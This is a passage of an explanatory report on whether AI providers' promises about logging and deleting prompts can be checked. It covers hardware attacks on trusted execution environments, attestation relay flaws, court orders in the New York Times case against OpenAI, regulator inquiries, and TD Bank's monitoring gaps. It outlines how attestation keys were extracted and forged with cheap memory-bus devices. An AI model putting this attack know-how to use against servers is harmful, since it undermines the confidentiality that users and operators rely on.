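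Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) tested in *TEE.fail* whether hobbyists could afford a physical attack. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000 and extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel server with trusted status. Whoever holds such a key can sign a false report on any computer. To demonstrate this, the team ran two applications without any hardware protection, one of them a front end for a language model, and both passed NVIDIA's check with an attestation from a different machine. The result on AMD's newest server chips was narrower, because the keys belonged to software inside a protected virtual machine.

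WireTap and Battering RAM, two attacks from shortly before TEE.fail, worked only on servers with older DDR4 memory, as SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains. TEE.fail works on DDR5, which the latest servers use.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) brought the price of the equipment down to $159, not counting research or assembly. Earlier DDR5 equipment was bulky and slowed the memory, which made it easier to notice. The new device runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. On Intel servers with the default memory setting, about half of the researchers' attempts exposed another customer's virtual machine, which kept running with an unchanged attestation. A stronger setting prevents that, but even then the researchers could make a virtual machine of their own pass as a trusted one.

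Fabricked and Mior had similar results on AMD chips. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) reports that an attacker who controlled only the server's software could read and change protected memory and forge attestations. AMD has fixed that flaw, but Mior is a separate one that opened a virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The Mior researchers tested a single chip and think two older generations may also be vulnerable. Skyfall's results are more limited, and the researchers modified their test machine to make the disk-encryption key easier to catch.

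While an AMD chip was starting up, Fabricked, Mior and an earlier attack called RMPocalypse all corrupted the table in which the chip records who owns each piece of memory. These were three separate flaws in the startup process, so a customer shouldn't assume that the next fix will leave no others.

### A genuine attestation from the wrong machine

Another 2026 finding concerns relay attacks, in which an impostor sits between the customer and the server. When a phone requests proof of what software a server is running, the impostor forwards the request to a genuine server and returns that server's attestation. Every signature is valid, but the phone then encrypts its messages to the impostor.

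Designers try to prevent it by including something specific to the connection in the attestation, such as a random number from the phone or the server's public key. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, tested seven ways of doing this with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, and found that all seven fail. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, attributes the failures to timing. In these designs, the server produces its attestation during connection setup, before the key that will encrypt the customer's data exists, so the attestation can't include anything derived from that key.

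If the attestation contains the server's public key, an impostor in the middle also needs the matching private key, which should never leave the virtual machine. Securitricks' *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), which reproduces the public record of the flaw in a product called Cocos AI, describes having that key as enough for the attack. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697* lists physical access and side channels (indirect clues, such as timing, that reveal a secret) among the ways the key could leak. Slides by Sardar (2026) add faulty code and designs in which another party supplies the key. The slides also show that if the attestation contains only the phone's random number, an attacker can relay that number to a genuine machine without stealing a key.

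#### How Meta's design came to be affected

*TLS and TEEs*, a response from the affected vendor, Cocos AI, says the researchers presented the flaw to an internet standards group in January 2026 and named Meta's Private Processing among the vulnerable systems. By then, two outside firms, Trail of Bits and NCC Group, had reviewed Meta's system. Trail of Bits lists 12 weeks of effort, and NCC Group also examined the attested connections.

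The missing random number that Trail of Bits found was a closely related problem, because it could have let an attacker run a fake server anywhere. Meta's fix stops an attacker from replaying an old attestation, but it doesn't stop a relay, which uses a new attestation made in response to the phone's own random number. In its April 2026 account of the review, Trail of Bits recommended tying the attestation to a value derived from the whole exchange that sets up the connection, and pointed to a draft standard for doing so.

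Sardar and colleagues argue that even extensive reviews by security firms often leave out formal analysis, the kind ProVerif performs, and so can miss subtle flaws. The criticism seems fair here, but the reviews are still useful, since the problem Trail of Bits did find would have been much easier to exploit repeatedly.

The August version of *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, 2026) classed Meta's system with those that rely on the random number alone. The September version, by Sardar and colleagues, moved Meta's updated specification to the group that also includes the public key, but still called it vulnerable. Meta's October guide describes using both the random number and the public key. It also says that the virtual machine creates a new key pair for every connection request. This makes the attack harder, because a thief would have to get a key that serves only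 one connection while the phone is opening that connection.

Someone who could do that by reading the virtual machine's memory could often read the messages there too, so a relay would gain them little. The flaw adds more danger when a key leaks in some other way. Sardar and colleagues mention weak random numbers, which can make keys predictable, and cite a fault that made some AMD chips return insufficiently random values while signalling success. They don't claim that this fault compromised Meta's system.

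#### How serious it is

The flaw in Cocos AI has an official severity score of 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for Fabricked. Sardar and colleagues conclude that attested connections are among the weakest links in confidential computing, but the score is a poor basis for that ranking. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-28509* (2026) shows that the assessment behind the 7.5 also rates the attack as highly complex and requiring local access. TEE.fail has no score because it has no entry in the public catalogue of flaws, so a ranking by score leaves out one of the most damaging attacks on the hardware.

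Van Lare accepts the research but objects to headlines that suggested the whole technology had failed. Van Lare argues that one way of linking an attestation to a connection needs replacing, but that the hardware and attestation itself are sound. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells an alternative, but is right about what the researchers tested, since they assumed that the hardware worked. Van Lare's further claim that Intel's and AMD's protections "still do what they claim" is less convincing, because the TEE.fail and Fabricked attacks were already public by then.

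A better design can fix the connection flaw. Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the connection is established, and several developers have acted. Privasys, a small vendor, moved to that method in September, and one vulnerable draft standard was withdrawn in July. As of September, the researchers still listed Meta and Edgeless Systems, a confidential-computing company, as vulnerable. WhatsApp users depend on Meta to make this change.

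### Who owns the building

These attacks are an argument against using attestation to check an AI provider. The customer wants proof that the provider isn't reading prompts, but the provider, or a company it pays, owns the building where the servers stand. Chip makers' guarantees exclude physical attacks, so attestation is weakest against the company the customer wants to check.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope. AMD gave the same reason in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its reply to an earlier attack, and SecurityWeek reports that Intel takes the same position. Customers can't count on exceptions, although AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a physical attack that the company considered out of scope but fixed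 anyway in December 2025.

Descriptions of the technology often promise more. Meta's guide cites an industry definition under which a TEE keeps data from unauthorised parties, and the guide's examples of these include the owner of the infrastructure and "anyone else with physical access to the hardware". It adds that the exact guarantees depend on the chip maker. Chuang and colleagues see a clear gap between design and use, because chip makers assume that the data centre's operator keeps the hardware safe, while many services use server TEEs so that customers won't have to trust the operator. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) makes a similar point about the need for physical access: "that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against."

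AMD's exclusions also go beyond physical access. *SNPeek* is AMD's reply to researchers who measured what a malicious hypervisor can learn from side channels. In it, AMD classes all the techniques they demonstrated as known and out of scope, though it says newer chips have features that help. Even without opening a server, a provider would still have some routes of attack that AMD doesn't promise to close.

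The defences Meta lists against physical attacks work mainly against outsiders. One is encrypting the virtual machine's memory, which TEE.fail showed to be insufficient on recent AMD chips. Another is ordinary data-centre security, which Meta itself runs. Another firm operates the outside relay, but the relay only hides who sent a message, and the message would still be readable on a compromised server.

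An attestation can't prove that a server's owner hasn't tampered with the server. It may still be useful as a check on a provider, depending on how well the available defences work and how much work cheating would take.

### Software fixes

Updates work well against Fabricked, Mior and Skyfall, because the customer's device can refuse to connect to a server that hasn't installed them. WhatsApp includes a minimum version for AMD's firmware, and Meta can't change the version recorded in a chip's certificate. Trail of Bits found that, before launch, the app accepted the version that the firmware itself reported, so an attacker who had compromised old firmware could have faked a newer version. Meta now checks the version that AMD has signed.

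Firmware updates don't protect customers immediately. AMD's firmware for Mior is dated August, but the company planned to give server makers the platform update only in December, and whoever runs the servers then has to install it. A provider that wanted to exploit the flaw would have no reason to install it quickly. Customers are protected only once their own software rejects the older version, and Meta decides when that happens for WhatsApp.

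No software update will fix TEE.fail on existing machines, because Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update can't change the memory encryption in current processors. Intel's earlier design for personal computers could detect tampering and old data, but it protected only up to 512 megabytes of memory. To protect as much as a terabyte, Intel adopted a simpler method without those safeguards, which created the weakness. DDRop depends on the same omission, since a server chip can confirm that data in memory is encrypted but not that it is current. Researchers still need to find a method that is both strong and fast at that scale, and providers would then have to buy new chips.

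### Proof of where a machine stands

After TEE.fail, some services began checking where a machine was as well as what it was running. Chuang and colleagues describe two versions of this check. In one, a user confirms that the hardware is in a secure cloud data centre. The stricter version accepts only specific processors that someone has confirmed are in a safe place. Several blockchain projects are adopting these checks, which they needed most urgently because many let anyone join with a machine at home.

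Trail of Bits reports that Meta had to add controls over which processors its system would trust, and Meta now publishes a similar list of authorised machines in its outside log. An attacker who extracted a key from a second-hand server could no longer pass that server off as one of Meta's.

This does little against Meta itself, because Meta decides which machines go on the list. Proof that a server is in Meta's data centre shows that Meta has physical control of it, which is the original problem. Proof of location helps a customer who trusts the owner of the building but no one else.

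### Splitting the operator from the provider

A more promising defence is to have one company write the software and another operate the machines. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust in confidential virtual machines, describes the technology's original purpose as letting a customer's software run privately while a cloud company manages the infrastructure. In that arrangement, the customer knows the software and has to worry only about the cloud company. An AI provider that owns its data centres controls both the software, which the customer did not write, and physical access to the machines.

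If the AI provider rents its machines, its engineers can't physically attach a device to a server. The cloud company's technicians can, but they don't control the AI provider's software or the list of approved versions. Apple's use of Google's data centres partly follows this pattern. Because Apple relies on more than one chip maker there, a stolen Intel key shouldn't be enough to forge the whole proof. A second signature would help less against someone who read the memory directly, because they wouldn't need to forge anything.

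Separation doesn't require the customer to trust either company completely, but the customer must trust them not to work together. Many AI companies have large contracts with their cloud suppliers, and some cloud companies own shares in AI companies. Someone with legal authority over the data centre could also compel access to the hardware, a risk De Meulemeester and colleagues list alongside rogue technicians and tampering during delivery. Chuang and colleagues advise that users of TEEs "must ensure they trust their cloud", which is sensible, but much of the appeal of TEEs was not having to.

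In a comment that Sardar and colleagues quote, Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, says confidential computing alone can't satisfy the requirements for digital sovereignty, because it doesn't remove dependence on other services such as identity and key management. A provider could rent its machines from an independent cloud company and still control the system that decides which users and servers get keys.

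### One server or the whole fleet

A physical attack requires tampering with each server, and a large provider may have thousands. At DDRop's price, the parts for 10,000 servers would cost about $1.6 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. Hiding the work would be harder. Even at ten minutes a server, it would take roughly 1,700 hours, and technicians who later repaired or replaced a machine might find the device. Many people would have to keep quiet for years. The difficulty of keeping the tampering secret is a real protection against mass surveillance by this method, although no study seems to have tested how likely staff would be to notice.

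The protection is weaker if the attacker can forge attestations. With the kind of Intel key that TEE.fail extracted, an attacker needs to compromise only one machine to make other computers look genuine. A list of approved processors limits this, because each false report would carry the identity of the chip whose key leaked. But a user sees only their own connections, so they would have no reason to suspect that chip.

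A provider might also tamper with a few servers and wait for requests to reach them. If the system assigns requests at random, a user's chance of reaching a compromised server is calculated the same way as an auditor's chance of finding one by sampling. A user who sends 100 requests has about a 63% chance of reaching at least one compromised server if 1% of servers are compromised, and about a 10% chance if 0.1% are. Random assignment therefore gives good protection to someone who occasionally asks a sensitive question, but less to a law firm that uses the service all day.

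As long as the system that assigns servers can't identify users, the provider would find it hard to target a particular person. It would collect a random sample of prompts without names attached, though the text of a prompt often reveals who wrote it.

### A rogue employee and a dishonest company

The published attacks are still difficult for an individual employee. DDRop requires both a visit to the server and control of its hypervisor and BIOS. Large companies often give rack access and software administration to different people, so an employee might need an accomplice. Mior doesn't require soldering, but it does require changes to the BIOS, which other staff could detect. On an ordinary server, by contrast, one administrator with the right password may be able to copy prompts in an afternoon.

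A dishonest company can give the same team access to the racks and the software, order them not to report what they find, and turn off the alarms. Attestation then offers much less protection, and a customer can't tell from it whether the company has done this. Physical tampering also leaves no entry in a transparency log, because a device attached to the memory doesn't change the software's fingerprint.

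All of these attacks have to be deliberate, but a provider can easily break a deletion promise by mistake. If an attested server has no way to export prompts, an engineer who wanted detailed logs to find a fault would have to release new software before any prompts could leave. A thief who broke into the provider's ordinary systems would face the same obstacle, unless they could also exploit one of the unpatched flaws.

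A provider that tampered with its own chips would also have a hard time calling it a mistake. Someone would have had to order the parts, attach them and write software to collect the results, while the company told customers it couldn't read their data. That could leave evidence such as purchase records, devices and witnesses. A provider with ordinary servers could get the same prompts by changing a setting, and might later be able to blame a bug.

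## What courts and regulators can compel

Courts and some regulators can order a company to hand over documents, make its employees testify under oath and punish it for lying. Customers, auditors and security researchers have none of these powers. If a provider tampered with its own servers, for example, a court or regulator could demand any purchase records and question any witnesses the tampering left behind. But they usually act only after someone has complained or suffered harm, and they look for evidence about that case rather than checking everything the company has promised.

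### Who can demand what

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its employees under oath. It can also require a company to choose and prepare someone to testify on its behalf about a list of topics. This can establish who could open a database, what a deletion program did and what engineers wrote to each other about it. But judges limit these demands to evidence that bears on the dispute and is worth the burden of producing it. A customer who merely suspects secret logging might not be able to obtain such evidence.

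Police can get a search warrant if they persuade a judge that the search will probably turn up evidence of a crime. They can seize machines, as investigators did in some of the VPN cases, but they usually send the warrant to the company, and its own staff look for the records. In October 2025 Forbes reported what it called the first known federal warrant asking OpenAI for a user's data. The suspect in a child abuse investigation had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT. A warrant like this can prove that a company kept a particular person's chats. If the company replies that it has none, investigators learn only that its own search found none, and that reply can be wrong, as the first one from IPVanish's owner was.

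European data protection authorities can investigate a company without waiting for a crime or a lawsuit. Article 58 of the GDPR lets them order the company to supply any information they need, audit it, and enter its premises and examine its computers, within the limits of national procedure. These powers also cover companies that handle data on someone else's behalf, so an authority could investigate the app that receives a prompt, the model provider that processes it, and the cloud company that hosts the model. It can also ban the processing, order deletion, and fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

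On paper, a data protection authority's power to inspect servers without the provider's invitation is the best anyone has for testing a no-logging claim. In practice, authorities mostly respond to complaints and reported breaches, and they tend to begin with written questions. In the complaint that reached the Irish regulator, OpenAI did the searching itself. The GDPR also covers only personal data, so a bank's confidential trading strategy would fall outside it unless the prompt also contained information about a person.

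The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act when a company misleads customers about something that matters to their decisions, as it did against TRUSTe. It has to show what the company told customers and what it did, and it can demand documents and testimony to find out. Deception is harder to prove when the promise was vague. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can seek penalties from one that breaks a settlement.

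### The order to keep deleted chats

The most revealing use of these powers against an AI provider so far is in a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news publishers brought similar suits. The publishers say OpenAI trained its models on their articles without permission and that ChatGPT sometimes repeats the articles to users. To prove the second point, they wanted to see users' chats, including those OpenAI was deleting.

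OpenAI (2025) said in a court filing that it stores consumers' chats until the user deletes them, then removes them from its systems within 30 days. It also said that it removes "Temporary Chats" within 30 days after the user closes them, and that it keeps API records for 30 days. OpenAI called its commitments to API customers "ironclad" in the filing, although a court had already overridden them.

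The publishers had first asked for an order to preserve everything in January 2025. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who manages the evidence in the case, refused, but asked OpenAI whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete. According to Wang's *Order* (2025), issued on 13 May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would set such data aside without a court order. Wang therefore ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even when a user had asked to delete the data or a privacy law might require it. Three days later, Wang declined to reconsider the order.

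The two sides disagreed about whether deleted chats were likely to differ from the rest. The publishers suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall were more likely to delete the evidence. OpenAI replied that the publishers had no support for this, and that the tens of billions of chats it had kept were more than enough for a sample. It also said the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the extra data had nothing to do with their claims. That figure would still allow up to 600,000 relevant chats in every 10 billion. Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the case, left the order in place on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein considered the publishers' theory a "permissible inference".

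According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and to the API. It did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI said it had never stored the ZDR customers' prompts. The court had confirmed the Enterprise exemption at a hearing on 27 May.

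OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, after four and a half months, under the court's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to dozens of websites that the publishers had named.

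In October, OpenAI said the data it still held was from April to September 2025, and that only a small legal and security team could access it. The April chats presumably survived because OpenAI hadn't finished deleting them when the order arrived in May. Someone who deleted a chat that spring could reasonably have thought it was gone by summer.

### Twenty million chats and a fight over sanctions

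The publishers also asked OpenAI to hand over 120 million of the chats it had kept in the ordinary way, and agreed to start with 20 million. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), OpenAI drew the 20 million at random from December 2022 to November 2024 and left out business, education and API customers. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations involving the publishers. Wang ordered it to produce the whole set, with identifying details removed. Stein upheld that decision in January 2026 and rejected OpenAI's privacy objection, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports.

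OpenAI delivered the chats in December, after an AI tool blacked out words or phrases in more than 19 billion places, roughly a thousand per chat. Wang called the result "unusable". In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million records from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

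On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that OpenAI told the court for two years that it couldn't readily search its training data or its chats. They say its representative, Vincent Monaco, contradicted this when he testified again in April 2026. Wang had ordered the second session after finding him poorly prepared for the first. The publishers say they then learned that OpenAI already had a searchable set of 78 million chats with identifying details removed. They also allege that OpenAI kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order and had to replace more than a million of the chats chosen for the 20 million sample.

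OpenAI disputes the publishers' account. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that the publishers were seeking an "end run around proving their case". OpenAI had told the court earlier that the 78 million chats were copies from the same pool as the sample and not a new source of data. No ruling on the motion seems to have appeared by early December, but Wang had already described an ongoing issue in February about "how and whether my May 13 order was complied with".

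The case is also undecided. In September, all sides asked Stein to rule without a trial on central questions, including whether training on the articles was legal. A trial could still follow, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). OpenAI says the 20 million chats contained 24 word-for-word reproductions, or about one per 830,000 chats, according to PPC Land. On 6 November, Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Authors Alliance, as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

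### What the case revealed about deletion

Some of the best evidence that OpenAI deletes chats comes from the publishers' lawyers opposing it. They had internal documents and sworn testimony, and every reason to look for surviving copies. They complained that OpenAI had destroyed billions of consumer chats and virtually all of its API records. Their complaint is more convincing than a privacy policy because they wanted those records to exist.

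Some copies may have survived. According to News Plaintiffs, OpenAI told the court in May 2026 that it holds even chats marked for deletion for 30 days so that it can go back to them. This is consistent with its published policy, but it means that an investigator can still get a deleted chat within that period. The 78 million copies show that a chat can also end up in a second dataset, which a user's delete button may not control. The public version of the publishers' motion blacks out much of the testimony about this dataset, so outsiders can't tell whether it included chats that users later deleted. OpenAI might also argue that its promise doesn't cover copies that no longer identify anyone.

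OpenAI's policies allowed it to keep data when the law required, so the preservation order did not make it break its written promise. But that exception can cover a lot of people. In a dispute between companies, one judge's order suspended deletion for hundreds of millions of people who were not involved in the case.

The case is much less informative about secret logging. The publishers wanted chats that OpenAI admitted recording and that the products' terms allowed it to record. No one checked whether OpenAI held prompts from ZDR customers, since the order didn't apply to them. The publishers' lawyers might have found an undisclosed store of prompts by chance while questioning OpenAI about its systems, but their public filings don't mention one. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the lawyers weren't looking for one and the filings have many gaps.

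The dispute over search tools is also a reason to be cautious about sworn evidence. Monaco signed five declarations for the court. If the publishers are right, those declarations were misleading about data that everyone knew existed, and it took at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings to find out. A company hiding a database that nobody had heard of would face fewer questions.

### Two official investigations

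South Korea's inquiry into DeepSeek shows what a regulator can add to an outside test. DeepSeek's chatbot became available in South Korea in January 2025, and the Personal Information Protection Commission soon began asking how the company handled data. In February, the commission said its own analysis had found the app communicating with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, but it did not yet know what information was passing between them. Recording an app's traffic usually reveals little more than this. DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea while the inquiry continued.

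In April, the commission announced that DeepSeek had been sending users' prompts and information about their devices and networks to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, without the consent that Korean law required. DeepSeek said it had used Volcano Engine to improve its service and had stopped sending the prompts on 10 April. The commission told DeepSeek to have the transferred prompts destroyed, and new downloads resumed later that month.

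The inquiry took about three months and established something customers couldn't have found out for themselves. But the commission had no power to enter a data centre in China and confirm that the prompts had been deleted. Italy's regulator learned even less. When it sent DeepSeek questions in January 2025, the company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. Article 58 gives an authority the right to enter a company's premises, but that is of little use if they are in a country that won't cooperate.

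Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, told users that it would delete their photos and videos if they deactivated their accounts. In its case against the company, the FTC alleged that until at least October 2019 Everalbum hadn't deleted any of these files and had kept them indefinitely. The agency also examined how Everalbum had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition software, and whether users had agreed to that use.

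Everalbum's January 2021 settlement with the FTC required it to delete the files of people who had deactivated their accounts, and the facial recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. Having to delete a model is a serious deterrent for an AI company, since the model may be worth far more than any likely fine. But Everalbum paid no penalty and had closed the app months earlier, so the settlement came too late to help anyone decide whether to trust it. FTC complaints also rarely explain how investigators learned what was on a company's servers, so it is hard to base other checks on them.

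Everalbum's failure was relatively easy to establish because it affected every deactivated account. An AI provider that deleted nearly all prompts on time but kept a few thousand for debugging would be much harder to catch.

### Orders to start logging and keep quiet

Authorities can order a company that truthfully says it keeps no logs to start keeping them. Proton Mail, an encrypted email service based in Switzerland, used to say on its website that by default it kept no records of IP addresses that could be linked to an account. In 2021, French police were investigating climate activists who had occupied buildings in Paris and used a Proton address. The police asked for help through Europol, the European Union's police agency, and the Swiss authorities ordered Proton to record the IP address of whoever used the account. Proton handed over the IP address and information about the user's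 device. The French police used the IP address to help identify an activist.

Proton said it couldn't appeal the order and hadn't known the target was a climate activist. Its encryption keeps it from reading stored messages, so it couldn't hand over their contents. After the case became public, Proton removed the claim about IP addresses from its home page and explained more clearly that Swiss law could force it to log them.

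The claim accurately described Proton's default settings, and an auditor who had inspected the servers a month earlier might well have confirmed it. But the activist needed assurance that Proton *couldn't* record the address. The same distinction applies to ZDR. OpenAI avoided the preservation order for ZDR customers because the order covered records that would otherwise be deleted, and OpenAI said it had none for those customers. An order like Proton's would cover future requests, so having no old records wouldn't exempt a provider from it.

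American judges can also order a communications company to record metadata about a person's future messages for up to 60 days at a time, and such an order normally forbids the company from telling that person. Recording the content requires a wiretap order, which is harder to get. Congress wrote the laws behind these orders for telephone and email companies, and how far they cover AI providers is less settled.

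Secrecy can also cover orders to change a company's product. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to customers' encrypted backups. British law prohibits a company from revealing such an order without permission. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from new users in Britain that month, but didn't publicly confirm the order. An AI provider under a similar order might have to leave an outdated promise on its website, and customers who read it and employees who answer questions about it might not know it was outdated.

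Attested servers would make such an order harder to obey in secret, because new software that could export prompts would have to appear in the public log. A government might instead order the provider to delay publishing the software itself, or use its legal power over the data centre to attack the hardware. No public case seems to have tested a conflict between a secrecy order and a transparency log.

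### Compared with the other checks

Courts and regulators can obtain evidence that no other check can, including private messages between engineers and testimony from former employees. Legal compulsion may be the only realistic way to expose physical tampering, which leaves a server's attestation unchanged. It is also the only check that makes it a crime to lie to investigators. The threat of legal action may influence even companies that never end up in court, because managers who approve a secret log know that any employee involved might have to testify about it.

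Legal compulsion is also slow. Almost three years after The Times sued, the court has not decided the main questions. South Korea's inquiry into DeepSeek took three months, which is fast for a regulator, but users could send a great many prompts in that time. By contrast, a phone can check an attestation before it sends anything, and a cache test needs only a few hundred requests.

The costs differ just as widely. O'Brien and Noveck (2026) report in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI in a high-stakes* that the Times has spent more than $28 million on its lawsuits against AI companies, including one against the search company Perplexity. OpenAI says it has spent millions of dollars and hundreds of hours producing evidence. The researchers who tested AI providers for shared caches paid less than $10 for each test of a chat model. Complaining to a regulator is free, but the regulator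 decides whether to investigate and what to ask.

Other customers may learn little even from a successful demand for evidence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that most of the testimony behind the publishers' request for sanctions is blacked out in the public court papers. The court also ordered a comparison of deleted chats with retained ones, but the result is blacked out in the publishers' motion.

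A customer who suspects secret logging usually needs some evidence that the provider broke a promise to persuade a judge or regulator to investigate, and the provider holds most of that evidence. Leaks, former employees and outside tests can supply a first piece. In the South Korean inquiry, it was the app's traffic to ByteDance, but a provider that copied prompts only within its own network would produce no such traffic.

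## What this means for oversight that relies on providers' monitoring

A government that relies on AI companies to catch people planning cyberattacks or biological weapons worries more about providers failing to log requests than about them logging in secret. It needs to know that the provider examined the requests and that its records contain everything they were supposed to.

Oversight of this kind assumes that the monitoring runs, that it covers all the relevant use, that nobody has altered the records, and that the overseers can see them. There is some way to check each assumption, but every check has a blind spot:

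| Assumption | Best available evidence | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The monitoring runs | An auditor's tests on live systems, or an attestation that the server has loaded the filter | A filter that runs but can't catch what it is meant to catch |
| It covers all relevant use | A comparison of monitoring results with a separate record of requests, such as billing data | Requests that appear in neither |
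| Nobody has altered the records | A log with cryptographically linked entries, checked against a copy outside the company | Anything that never entered the log |
| Overseers can see the records | A legal right to inspect and copy them | Records that the company doesn't hold |

Customers can contribute very little. They can see that a filter works when it blocks a request, but when a request goes through, they can't tell whether the filter approved it or never examined it. Auditors can test live systems, though they may test only the controls the company has listed, as PwC did at Facebook. Courts can obtain evidence on all four points, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

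The share of traffic a provider monitors is especially hard to check, because a company that examines a tenth of its traffic can have records as tidy as one that examines all of it. An American bank came close to doing this for years.

### TD Bank's unmonitored transactions

American law requires banks to look for money laundering. At a large bank, software flags transactions that match rules called scenarios. Analysts review these alerts and report suspicious activity to the Treasury.

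In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to charges that included conspiring to launder money. According to the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which the bank agreed was accurate, its monitoring software did not check domestic electronic transfers, most cheques, transfers between TD accounts and many other types of transaction.

Between 1 January 2018 and 12 April 2024, the software failed to screen 92% of the bank's transactions by number (more than 14.6 billion) and 74% by value (more than $18.3 trillion). These figures imply that the average unscreened transaction was worth about $1,250 and the average screened one about $5,000, so the software screened larger payments at a higher rate. Most of the $18.3 trillion was presumably legitimate. The three laundering networks in the case moved about $670 million through the bank, and some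 of their activity triggered alerts.

The bank's programme "appeared adequate on paper", with a qualified officer in charge, written policies and some working controls. But all four assumptions failed.

In July 2021, executives told the bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), that they were monitoring payments through Zelle, a service for sending money to other people. The software did check these payments, but its rules could hardly ever have triggered an alert. They flagged more than $10,000 in deposits or $9,000 in transfers within five days, while personal customers had a Zelle limit of $10,000 in 30 days.

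Around 2011, the bank had also switched off several rules for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to adjust them, and it left them off until late 2022. During that time, one laundering network put more than $122 million in cash into a single account without triggering an alert. One of the disabled rules would have produced about 161 alerts.

Other records were wrong from the start. The bank filed 564 reports on large cash transactions, worth about $413 million, that didn't name the man who carried out the transactions. Branch staff had noticed him and reported his network internally. The understaffed team that received the internal reports told several branches they didn't need to send more unless the activity changed or continued beyond 60 days.

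Even accurate records didn't always help. Throughout 2020, one executive regularly received reports that singled out the network's transactions. She was the only recipient, but she said she hadn't read them carefully because she assumed other executives were getting them too.

### How the gap came to light

Some employees had known about the gap for years. After a risk assessment in 2012, staff proposed screening the electronic transfers, and an executive rejected the idea. Another employee raised the problem in 2019 and 2020, again without success. The bank expected its departments to keep their budgets flat, and managers postponed or cancelled improvements to save money.

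Outsiders had seen parts of the problem too. In 2013 the OCC and the Treasury's financial crime unit fined the bank $37.5 million for failing to report a Ponzi scheme in time. Over the next eight years, the OCC, the bank's internal auditors and three consultants all criticised its monitoring. The bank told the OCC in 2017, 2018 and 2019 that it was developing tougher rules for high-risk customers, but it never introduced them.

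Criminal investigators found much of what the software had missed. They alerted the bank to one laundering network in April 2022, and in October 2023 they arrested an employee who had opened accounts for launderers in return for bribes. The agreed facts don't include what prompted the federal investigation or when regulators learned how large the gap was.

TD Bank agreed to pay $1.8 billion and accept an independent monitor, according to the Department of Justice. It also had to cap the total assets of its American banks at $434 billion (Axios, *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case*, 2024).

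An examiner could easily have found a gap this large by picking two transactions at random from everything the bank processed and checking whether the software had screened them. There was a 99% chance that it had missed at least one. An examiner who started from the alerts could have reviewed thousands of them without seeing the problem, because every alert came from a transaction that the software had screened. Finding the gap wouldn't have been enough, though, because people inside the bank had already found it.

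A gap in an AI provider's monitoring could be harder to measure than a gap in a bank's. A bank has to record every transaction to know how much money is in each account, so it was possible to count the unscreened ones years later, and even to work out how many alerts the retired rule would have produced. An AI provider doesn't keep the prompts of zero data retention (ZDR) customers, so it can't rerun a rule on them. If it keeps only safety signals, a request that never reached the filter won't appear among them. Billing metadata could still show that the request existed, but not what was in it.

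### European record-keeping duties

The European Union's AI Act will require companies to keep logs for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, and AI in some products that already have to meet European safety rules. Under *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and follow how the systems are working.

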